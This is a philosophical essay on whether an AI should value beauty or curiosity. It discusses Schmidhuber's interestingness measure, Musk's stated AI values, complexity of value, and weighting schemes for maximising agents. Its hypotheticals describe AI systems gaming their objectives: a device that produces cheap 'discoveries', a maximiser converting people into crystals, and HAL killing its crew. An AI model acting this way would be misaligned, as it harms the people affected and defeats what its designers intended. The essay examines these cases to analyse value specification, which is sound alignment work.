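Yudkowsky used the story to argue that when people propose a goal for an AI, they think of attractive ways to pursue it and can't search all the other ways as thoroughly as a powerful AI could. Schmidhuber thought of physics and painting because those are the ways humans find patterns, and nobody had given him a reason to think about ciphers.

The example shows that one formula is a bad *sole* objective for a powerful agent, but the formula doesn't reward beauty, so the example doesn't show that beauty lacks intrinsic value. Most people, including Hutcheson, would call a million 1s monotonous. The AI also need not feel the fitting emotion that Moore required for appreciation, and it is hard to say what emotion would fit a million 1s.

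This case is a bigger problem for someone who thinks discovery is good in itself. The AI discovers a real regularity every ten seconds, so if the value of a discovery were the number of bits it saved, the AI would have close to the best life an inquiring mind could have. Hardly anyone will accept that. But a defender of discovery can respond by rejecting bits saved as the measure of value. Memorising a telephone directory also gives someone thousands of true beliefs, and people who value knowledge have never felt obliged to admire it. They usually say that some truths are deeper or more important than others. However, they have no formula for depth, so they can't give a machine a precise measure of it.

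Hedonism faces a similar problem. An AI whose only goal was to produce pleasure would also look for the easiest way to do it, and the result might be just as far from anything its designers had pictured. Some hedonists would accept that result, however strange, as long as the pleasure was real. An admirer of harmony could also accept a universe full of simple, perfectly ordered patterns, but could hardly accept the device, because its output has to look disordered until the key is supplied.

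### Expected progress

Schmidhuber has since revised the definition of interestingness. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that, with the old measure, an agent can tell how much it has learned only after it has done the work. But an AI that improves itself by generating its own problems and training data has to decide beforehand which of them are worth the effort. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as *expected future* compression progress. This is closer to ordinary usage, since people call a thing interesting when they suspect there is more to find out about it.

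They then ask whether past progress is a guide to future progress. An agent joins a new object to its compressed record of everything so far, and searches for shorter descriptions of the two together. As it puts in more effort, the length of the best description stays level for a while and then drops whenever the agent finds a new regularity. Let *t* be how far the agent has searched, measured by the complexity of the models it has considered, and let *m* be the point at which the last drop occurred. The probability of another drop is roughly

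2^−(*t* − *m*),

ignoring a correction that depends on the length of the data. Each further bit of complexity searched without success halves the chance, so after a gap of 20 bits another breakthrough is about a thousand times less likely than after a gap of 10. How large the earlier breakthroughs were makes almost no difference.

These results depend on which data the world is likely to contain. One assumption is that short strings of data are the most likely, and another is that the most likely strings are those produced by short programs. With 100 bits of complexity still to search, expected further progress is about 2,475 times as great under the second assumption as under the first. Under a third assumption, which penalises long-running programs, almost no further progress is expected. The proofs also involve running times too long for any physical computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber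 ran every program up to a certain length on three very simple kinds of computer, with about 2.3 billion programs in the largest test. Recent progress again predicted further progress, and the prospects declined as the gap grew.

Whether the new definition rules out Yudkowsky's device depends on what the agent can do to make progress. In *Position*, their slides for a 2026 machine learning conference, Schmidhuber and Herrmann refer to expected progress "under further engagement". If engagement includes waiting for the key, a freshly encrypted stream is about the most interesting thing possible, because the agent can expect to save nearly a million bits in the next few seconds. If engagement means only thinking harder about data the agent already has, as in the proofs, the stream looks hopeless, since no feasible search will find the key. But on this reading, an astronomer's first few sightings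 of a comet may look equally hopeless until she has waited for more.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that a better theory would take account of a thing's whole history of progress. The weather, living things and the Mandelbrot set seem to offer new regularities at one level after another, each raising new puzzles. The device lacks this depth, because finding one key doesn't help the agent find the next. A measure of layered structure might therefore rank biology above the device, although they say that defining one remains a challenge. The measure would also need to be checked against a device that hides one encrypted stream inside another.

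They do not claim that interesting things are beautiful, or that finding them is good in itself. They present interestingness as a rule of thumb for deciding what to learn next, and whether that learning is worth anything depends on what it is for. A hedonist, for example, could use their rule to choose which experiments to run on pain relief. They come closest to a claim about value in their closing sentence, where they look forward to systems that seek out the richness of the universe for themselves.

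## Beauty as a value for humanity's successors

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, also wants machines to be curious, but he wants them to care about beauty too. On a podcast with the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath in November 2025, he called truth, beauty and curiosity the three most important things for AI (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2025).

Musk explained two of the three. He thinks an AI that has to believe falsehoods may go insane, and his example is HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL had orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them find out about it, and concluded that it should deliver them dead. Musk also thinks a curious AI would rather see humanity continue than exterminate it, because people are more interesting than no people. He called Mars, by comparison, "basically a bunch of rocks". When Kamath asked what he meant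 by an appreciation of beauty, Musk struggled to answer, and later said only that beauty is hard to describe but "you know it when you see it".

Musk still had beauty on his list in January 2026, when he said on the *Moonshots* podcast that an AI that cares about truth, curiosity and beauty will care about us (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He added that if it has a sense of beauty, "it will be a great future", but he didn't say why.

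He may have dropped beauty since then. According to The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, he recommended only truth-seeking and curiosity in a clip that circulated on X early in 2026, though he may have recorded it earlier. He again named only those two in the excerpts that TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈* gives in Chinese from an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which aired on 23 October 2026. Musk also told Isaacson that an AI vastly more intelligent than people probably wouldn't care about them at all, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in the jungle. That prediction is hard to reconcile with what he said in January.

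In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) calls Musk's ideas about how to give AI good goals "confused at best". He credits Musk with admitting that people won't control something far more intelligent than they are, but objects that Musk still plans to build it. The press was less critical. ThePrint, for instance, repeated the three values in *5 explosive predictions that Elon Musk made on Nikhil Kamath's podcast* (2025) without asking what beauty was supposed to do.

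Musk doesn't say why an AI that loved beauty would keep people. It might do so because it found them beautiful, or because they make beautiful things. But the case for complexity of value, which starts from a much longer list than Musk's, gives reason to doubt such arguments.

### Frankena's list

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes William Frankena's list in full and presents its items as things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness and health; pleasure and happiness; knowledge and wisdom; beauty, harmony and proportion in the objects people contemplate; aesthetic experience; virtue; love and friendship; a just distribution of goods and evils; harmony and proportion in one's own life; achievement, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. The fact that people value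 these things doesn't prove that any of them is good. The item on beauty also refers to contemplation, so someone could accept the whole list and still think unseen beauty worthless.

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, cites Frankena in arguing against simple goals for AI. He noticed that people new to the problem of making a superintelligent AI turn out well often propose a simple design they think is enough. A common defence is that the AI would pursue everything else as a means to its goal. Defenders might say, for example, that an AI that wanted only to make people happy would leave them free, because freedom makes people happy.

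Arbital answers that one has to consider what else would make people happy. An AI with little power might increase freedom a little, but a very powerful one could produce far more happiness by making a vast number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Such brains would have no use for freedom or string quartets.

Musk's argument from curiosity has the same weakness. He expects an AI to keep people as a means to an interesting universe, but he compares people only with rocks. A powerful AI might design creatures it found more interesting than people, or find people most interesting when they are at war. A love of beauty wouldn't protect people any better. An AI might prefer landscapes without people in them, as visitors to a national park often do, and it could learn all it wanted from Haydn's quartets without keeping any composers.

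Yudkowsky's argument shows that people who care about the other items on Frankena's list can't count on a happiness maximiser to provide them. It doesn't refute hedonism, because a hedonist can welcome the happy brains if their pleasure is real.

Even a hedonist would have trouble telling an AI what happiness is. In an example on Arbital, the AI first offers to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a perfect simulation. Each suggestion meets all the instructions given so far. A hedonist might accept the wire, but would still need to explain why the programs don't count as happy.

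Arbital adds that value is fragile, meaning that a specification missing one small part may lose nearly all the value. Its example is an AI that has learned everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that nobody could write out everything people value, but he thinks this is unnecessary because language models absorb people's values along with their knowledge when they learn from human writing. This is plausible for beauty, since a model can learn from thousands of concert reviews without anyone giving it a formula. Yudkowsky also recommended that an AI learn its values in detail from human beings. But someone can know what other people find beautiful without caring about it. Heylighen thinks language models have no goals of their own, which is reassuring in a tool but makes it hard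 to see what they would do with the future if they inherited it.

### A small weight on a cheap good

Suppose the designers of an AI do manage to make it care about beauty for its own sake. They may then have a different problem. Take a value-maximising agent, which chooses whatever it expects to yield the largest total of some specified value, and give it two goods to add up. The numbers in this example are invented. One unit of matter can support either 1 unit of welfare or 1,000 units of beauty that nobody will ever see, such as crystals in a sealed cave. Because unseen beauty seems much less important than welfare, the designers give it a weight of 0.01. If *W* is the amount of welfare and *B* the amount of unseen beauty, the agent maximises

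*V* = *W* + 0.01 × *B*.

A unit of matter is therefore worth 1 if used for welfare and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 if used for crystals. So the agent turns everything it can reach, including the people, into crystals.

An agent that maximises a simple sum puts everything into whichever good yields more value per unit of matter, though the designers may have expected a weight of 0.01 to give beauty about one per cent of the resources. If the weight had been 0.0005, a unit of matter would have been worth only 0.5 as crystals, and the agent wouldn't have made any. The change comes at exactly 0.001, so raising the weight from 0.0009 to 0.0011 would turn a universe without crystals into a universe of crystals.

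To choose the weight safely, they would also have to know how easily some future technology could make beautiful things. Heylighen doubts that people can set such weights even for ordinary shopping. He asks what number could express how elegant a product is, and whether sustainability should count one and a half times as much as safety or three times as much. He also points out that the values may not combine by simple addition.

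Any two goods that add up in this way will compete for all the available resources. Unseen beauty is especially likely to win because it may require so few of them. A crystal only has to be left alone, while a mind needs a brain or a computer, and probably other minds for company. Moore's view that the needs of conscious beings come before mere beauty would prevent the disaster, but giving beauty a small weight is a poor way to express that view.

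### Four remedies

The table shows how much matter the agent would use for unseen beauty under the simple sum and four other rules, both when it controls a million units of matter and when it controls 100.

| Rule | Spent on unseen beauty, out of 1,000,000 units | Spent on unseen beauty, out of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| Add welfare and weighted beauty | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Count beauty only when someone appreciates it | 0 | 0 |
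| Stop counting weighted beauty at a total of 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Use beauty only to break ties in welfare | 0 | 0 |
| Don't maximise; keep both goods within limits | Depends on the limits | Depends on the limits |

If beauty counts only when someone appreciates it, crystals that nobody sees are worthless to the agent. But if a crystal had its full value as soon as anyone admired it, the agent could keep one immortal observer to admire the crystals and get rid of everybody else. It would be safer for the designers to count the observer's appreciation, since one mind can take in only so much. Even then, the agent might prefer many very simple minds that watched the same sunset forever, if they took fewer resources to run than people with jobs and friends. Counting only appreciated beauty would also require anyone who believes that unseen beauty has value to give up that belief.

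A cap works well when there is plenty of matter. With a million units, the agent needs only 100 to reach the cap of 1,000, and it uses the other 999,900 for welfare. But with only 100 units, it uses them all on crystals to reach the cap, so everyone on a small planet still dies. The designers could avoid this by capping the share of matter the agent may use for beauty. Any cap also conflicts with Moore's strict definition of intrinsic value. If the agent reaches the cap after making one cave of crystals, a second, identical cave adds no value.

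Using beauty only to break ties in welfare fits Moore's two worlds, because neither contains any welfare. Elsewhere, exact ties hardly ever occur, so an agent planning a road would destroy a gorge that nobody visits if this saved one driver a second of annoyance. The designers could tell the agent to treat all outcomes within one per cent of the highest attainable welfare as tied. If it instead compared each outcome only with the one before, it could repeatedly give up one per cent of welfare for a little more beauty, and would lose about half of the welfare after 69 steps. Comparing every outcome with the best one lets the agent sacrifice at most one per cent of attainable welfare for beauty, which seems quite reasonable, although the exact percentage is arbitrary.

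The last remedy is not to maximise at all, which Schwitzgebel and Metz would favour for other reasons. Heylighen draws a version of it from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. A good gardener does something like this with water, light and space. An agent that worked this way might keep welfare above one level and beauty above another, and would have no reason to devote the whole galaxy to either. The limits could also be rough, since it is easier to tell that a city has too few trees than to say how many hours of happiness a tree is worth.

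However, such an agent would accept a drab future that was barely within the limits, even if a splendid one was equally easy to achieve. It might also decide that the easiest way to stay within the limits is to build a second agent that maximises something. The designers could address the first problem by adding a preference for the better of two acceptable futures, but they would have to be careful not to turn the agent back into a maximiser.

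Someone who thinks beauty matters only when people appreciate it would naturally count appreciation. Someone who thinks unseen beauty has value would do better to limit its share of the resources, which preserves some of it without ever requiring us to sacrifice everyone for it.

### Bostrom's society without minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future much like the one that Arbital's forgetful AI would produce. He compared it to a Disneyland without children, because the society would have marvellous technology and structures more intricate than anything on Earth today, but nobody in it would be conscious.

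A hedonist will say that this future is worth nothing, which makes it exactly as good as empty space and better than a world with slightly more pain than pleasure. Heathwood's preference theory implies the same, because on his view people benefit only if they are aware of getting what they want. A less strict preference theorist might count the machines' goals, or the wishes of people alive today who would like their cities to outlast them. But it would be strange to call the future good because a program that feels nothing has finished its task.

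Objective list theorists don't clearly have more to praise, even though the machines might prove theorems and build great cathedrals. These theorists list what is good *for someone*, and it is hard to see whom the theorems would benefit. The machines have no feelings, so they also can't appreciate their cathedrals, at least as Moore understood appreciation. In 1903 Moore would still have found a little value in the cathedrals' beauty, but by 1912 he would have found none.

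Nozick's theory is much more favourable. If value is mostly organic unity, a more intricate society that is just as well integrated might be worth more than ours. Nozick could soften this conclusion by counting pleasure as a separate value, but he would then need to say how much pleasure makes up for the difference in unity. Whitehead would deny that a society entirely without experience is possible.

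If the only alternative to Bostrom's society is bare rock, many people will feel that the cathedrals add something, although they may be imagining how the cathedrals would look to a visitor. If the alternative is a planet with one contented mouse, people who choose the mouse may still think the cathedrals have some value, but less than a very small amount of happiness. If the alternative is ten billion happy people, hardly anyone will choose the cathedrals.

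Unseen beauty might still be useful as insurance, since nobody knows which machines would be conscious. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity's successors will be conscious, and that a future of happy successors is worth 100. If they feel nothing, their future is worth 0, or 1 if they have filled it with beautiful things. The expected value is 50 without the beauty and 50.5 with it. Raising the chance that they are conscious from 50 to 51 per cent would add about twice as much as the beauty does. So even someone who believes unseen beauty has value should probably care more about finding out which machines can feel.

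### Recognising beauty and caring about it

Musk didn't say how to give an AI a sense of beauty, but Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, claims that learning systems come to represent beauty without special instruction. An image model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, so that pictures it treats as similar end up close together. One can compare two models by counting how many of a picture's nearest neighbours they share. If they share four out of ten, the overlap for that picture is 40 per cent.

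Rusnak measured this kind of overlap between a model called DINOv2 and four others, using photographs that people had rated for beauty. The overlap was greater for beautiful photographs than for ugly or middling ones. One of the four, VICReg, was trained on images alone, so it couldn't have picked up the pattern from captions. Another, ChineseCLIP, was trained almost entirely on Chinese data, which makes it less likely that the pattern merely reflects Western taste.

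Rusnak also tested two more ordinary explanations for why the models agreed more about the beautiful pictures. One was that these pictures were more like the models' training images, but by his measure they were less like a standard set of training images than the ugly ones were. The other was that they showed fewer kinds of things, perhaps mostly sunsets, which would have made them easier to group. So he allowed only one picture for each kind of object and added a collection of mainly Asian art that Chinese judges had rated. The models still agreed more about the beautiful pictures.

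Rusnak concludes that beauty has an objective basis in the structure of the world. He may be right, but we would also expect his results if highly rated photographs tend to be sharp and well lit, with one clear subject, and if such photographs are easier for any model to place. Hutcheson could accept the results too, since he thought a real quality in objects causes the idea of beauty in human minds. The models also had some human guidance. As Rusnak stresses, people decide what to photograph and which photographs to put online, so even a model trained without captions learns from pictures people have chosen.

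A system can represent beauty without valuing it. A burglar may recognize the finest painting in a house and care only about its price. Overlap between two models' representations shows that they group beautiful pictures in similar ways, but not that either model would act to protect one.

Anthropic hopes its models will do more than recognize beauty. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it says it wants Claude to be able to appreciate the beauty and wonder of the world, where appropriate. It also hopes that Claude can play and be creative, but it doesn't rank beauty with safety, ethics or helpfulness among its main priorities, so its aim is much more modest than Musk's. Whether Claude could ever appreciate beauty in Moore's sense depends on whether it can feel anything. Heylighen thinks that language models can't, because they have no vulnerable body to keep alive,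 but he notes that a growing number of observers suspect that they are conscious.

### Would a love of beauty make a successor worth having?

A successor is an artificial or altered being that would inherit the future from present humanity. Musk seems to expect one soon. According to The Business Times' *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, he says AI will leave all humans powerless in as little as five years. Mowshowitz reads him as having decided this will be all right as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Musk's remarks to Kamath partly support this reading, since he said his philosophy is to expand consciousness, but he also said he didn't want humanity to disappear.

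The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humanity should deliberately bring about its own extinction to make way for artificial successors. He began with the principle that if people can give future generations a much better world while giving up fairly little themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do it. He then supposed that people will one day be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits they choose. They could give these creatures better lives than humans have, so the planet's resources would do more good if they went to the creatures.

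How the creatures should be designed depends on what makes a life better. A hedonist would give them as much pleasure as possible, and would add a love of music only if it was an efficient source of pleasure. An objective list theorist might design creatures that could follow forty lines of counterpoint as easily as people follow four, and think them better off for it even if they felt no more pleasure than people do. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, Shiller's argument has some extra support, since artificial creatures might be much better at it than people are.

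But people who love beautiful things don't usually treat them as replaceable. A curator who could burn a good Vermeer and get a slightly better painting in exchange would refuse, and most people would think she was right. If she is, being able to replace something with a better thing isn't always a good enough reason to destroy it. The same may be true of humanity. Shiller could answer that his creatures would be *much* better off, and perhaps the curator should give in if the new painting is good enough. Still, it is odd to argue for replacing people by appealing to the love of beauty, which tends to make people want to keep what they have.

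The entrepreneur and writer Daniel Faggella has a more demanding standard. He would hand over the future only to a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. He emphasises consciousness and autopoiesis, and by autopoiesis he means an open-ended ability to develop new powers. Heylighen uses the word in its older biological sense, for the way living things continually produce and maintain themselves, and denies that language models have it.

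Beauty isn't one of Faggella's two qualities, and it couldn't replace consciousness. A successor that filled the galaxy with cathedrals and felt nothing would only have built Bostrom's society. But anything that appreciates beauty in Moore's sense has feelings, so it must be conscious. If people could be sure that an AI appreciated a quartet, they would know that the future wouldn't be empty. However, a machine that only recognised beauty might describe the quartet just as movingly, so an AI's praise would be poor evidence that it appreciated the music.

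A conscious successor that loves beauty could still be cruel. It might admire the chase on a savannah, as Augustine did, and breed more antelopes to suffer in it. Or it might love humans the way a collector loves butterflies, and keep a few fine specimens. Musk predicts that an AI with his three values will care about us, but it could care about us for our beauty and care very little about how we feel. People should obviously prefer a kind successor with no sense of beauty to a cruel one with excellent taste.

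So a love of beauty may make a good successor better, though it can't make a successor worth having. If two kinds of successor were equally kind and equally happy, but only one ever stopped to look at a sunset, someone who thinks appreciation is good in itself would hope for that one. A hedonist would be indifferent, because equal happiness means that beauty gives that kind no more pleasure overall than the other has.

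What successors would find beautiful also matters. Hutcheson thought that creatures with different senses might delight in things that people find shapeless or loathsome. If he was right, an AI could care deeply about beauty and find none in the Louvre. Its taste should overlap with human taste, at least for photographs, if Rusnak is right. But that overlap might come from training on pictures made by people, and might fade as successors learned from pictures they had made themselves.
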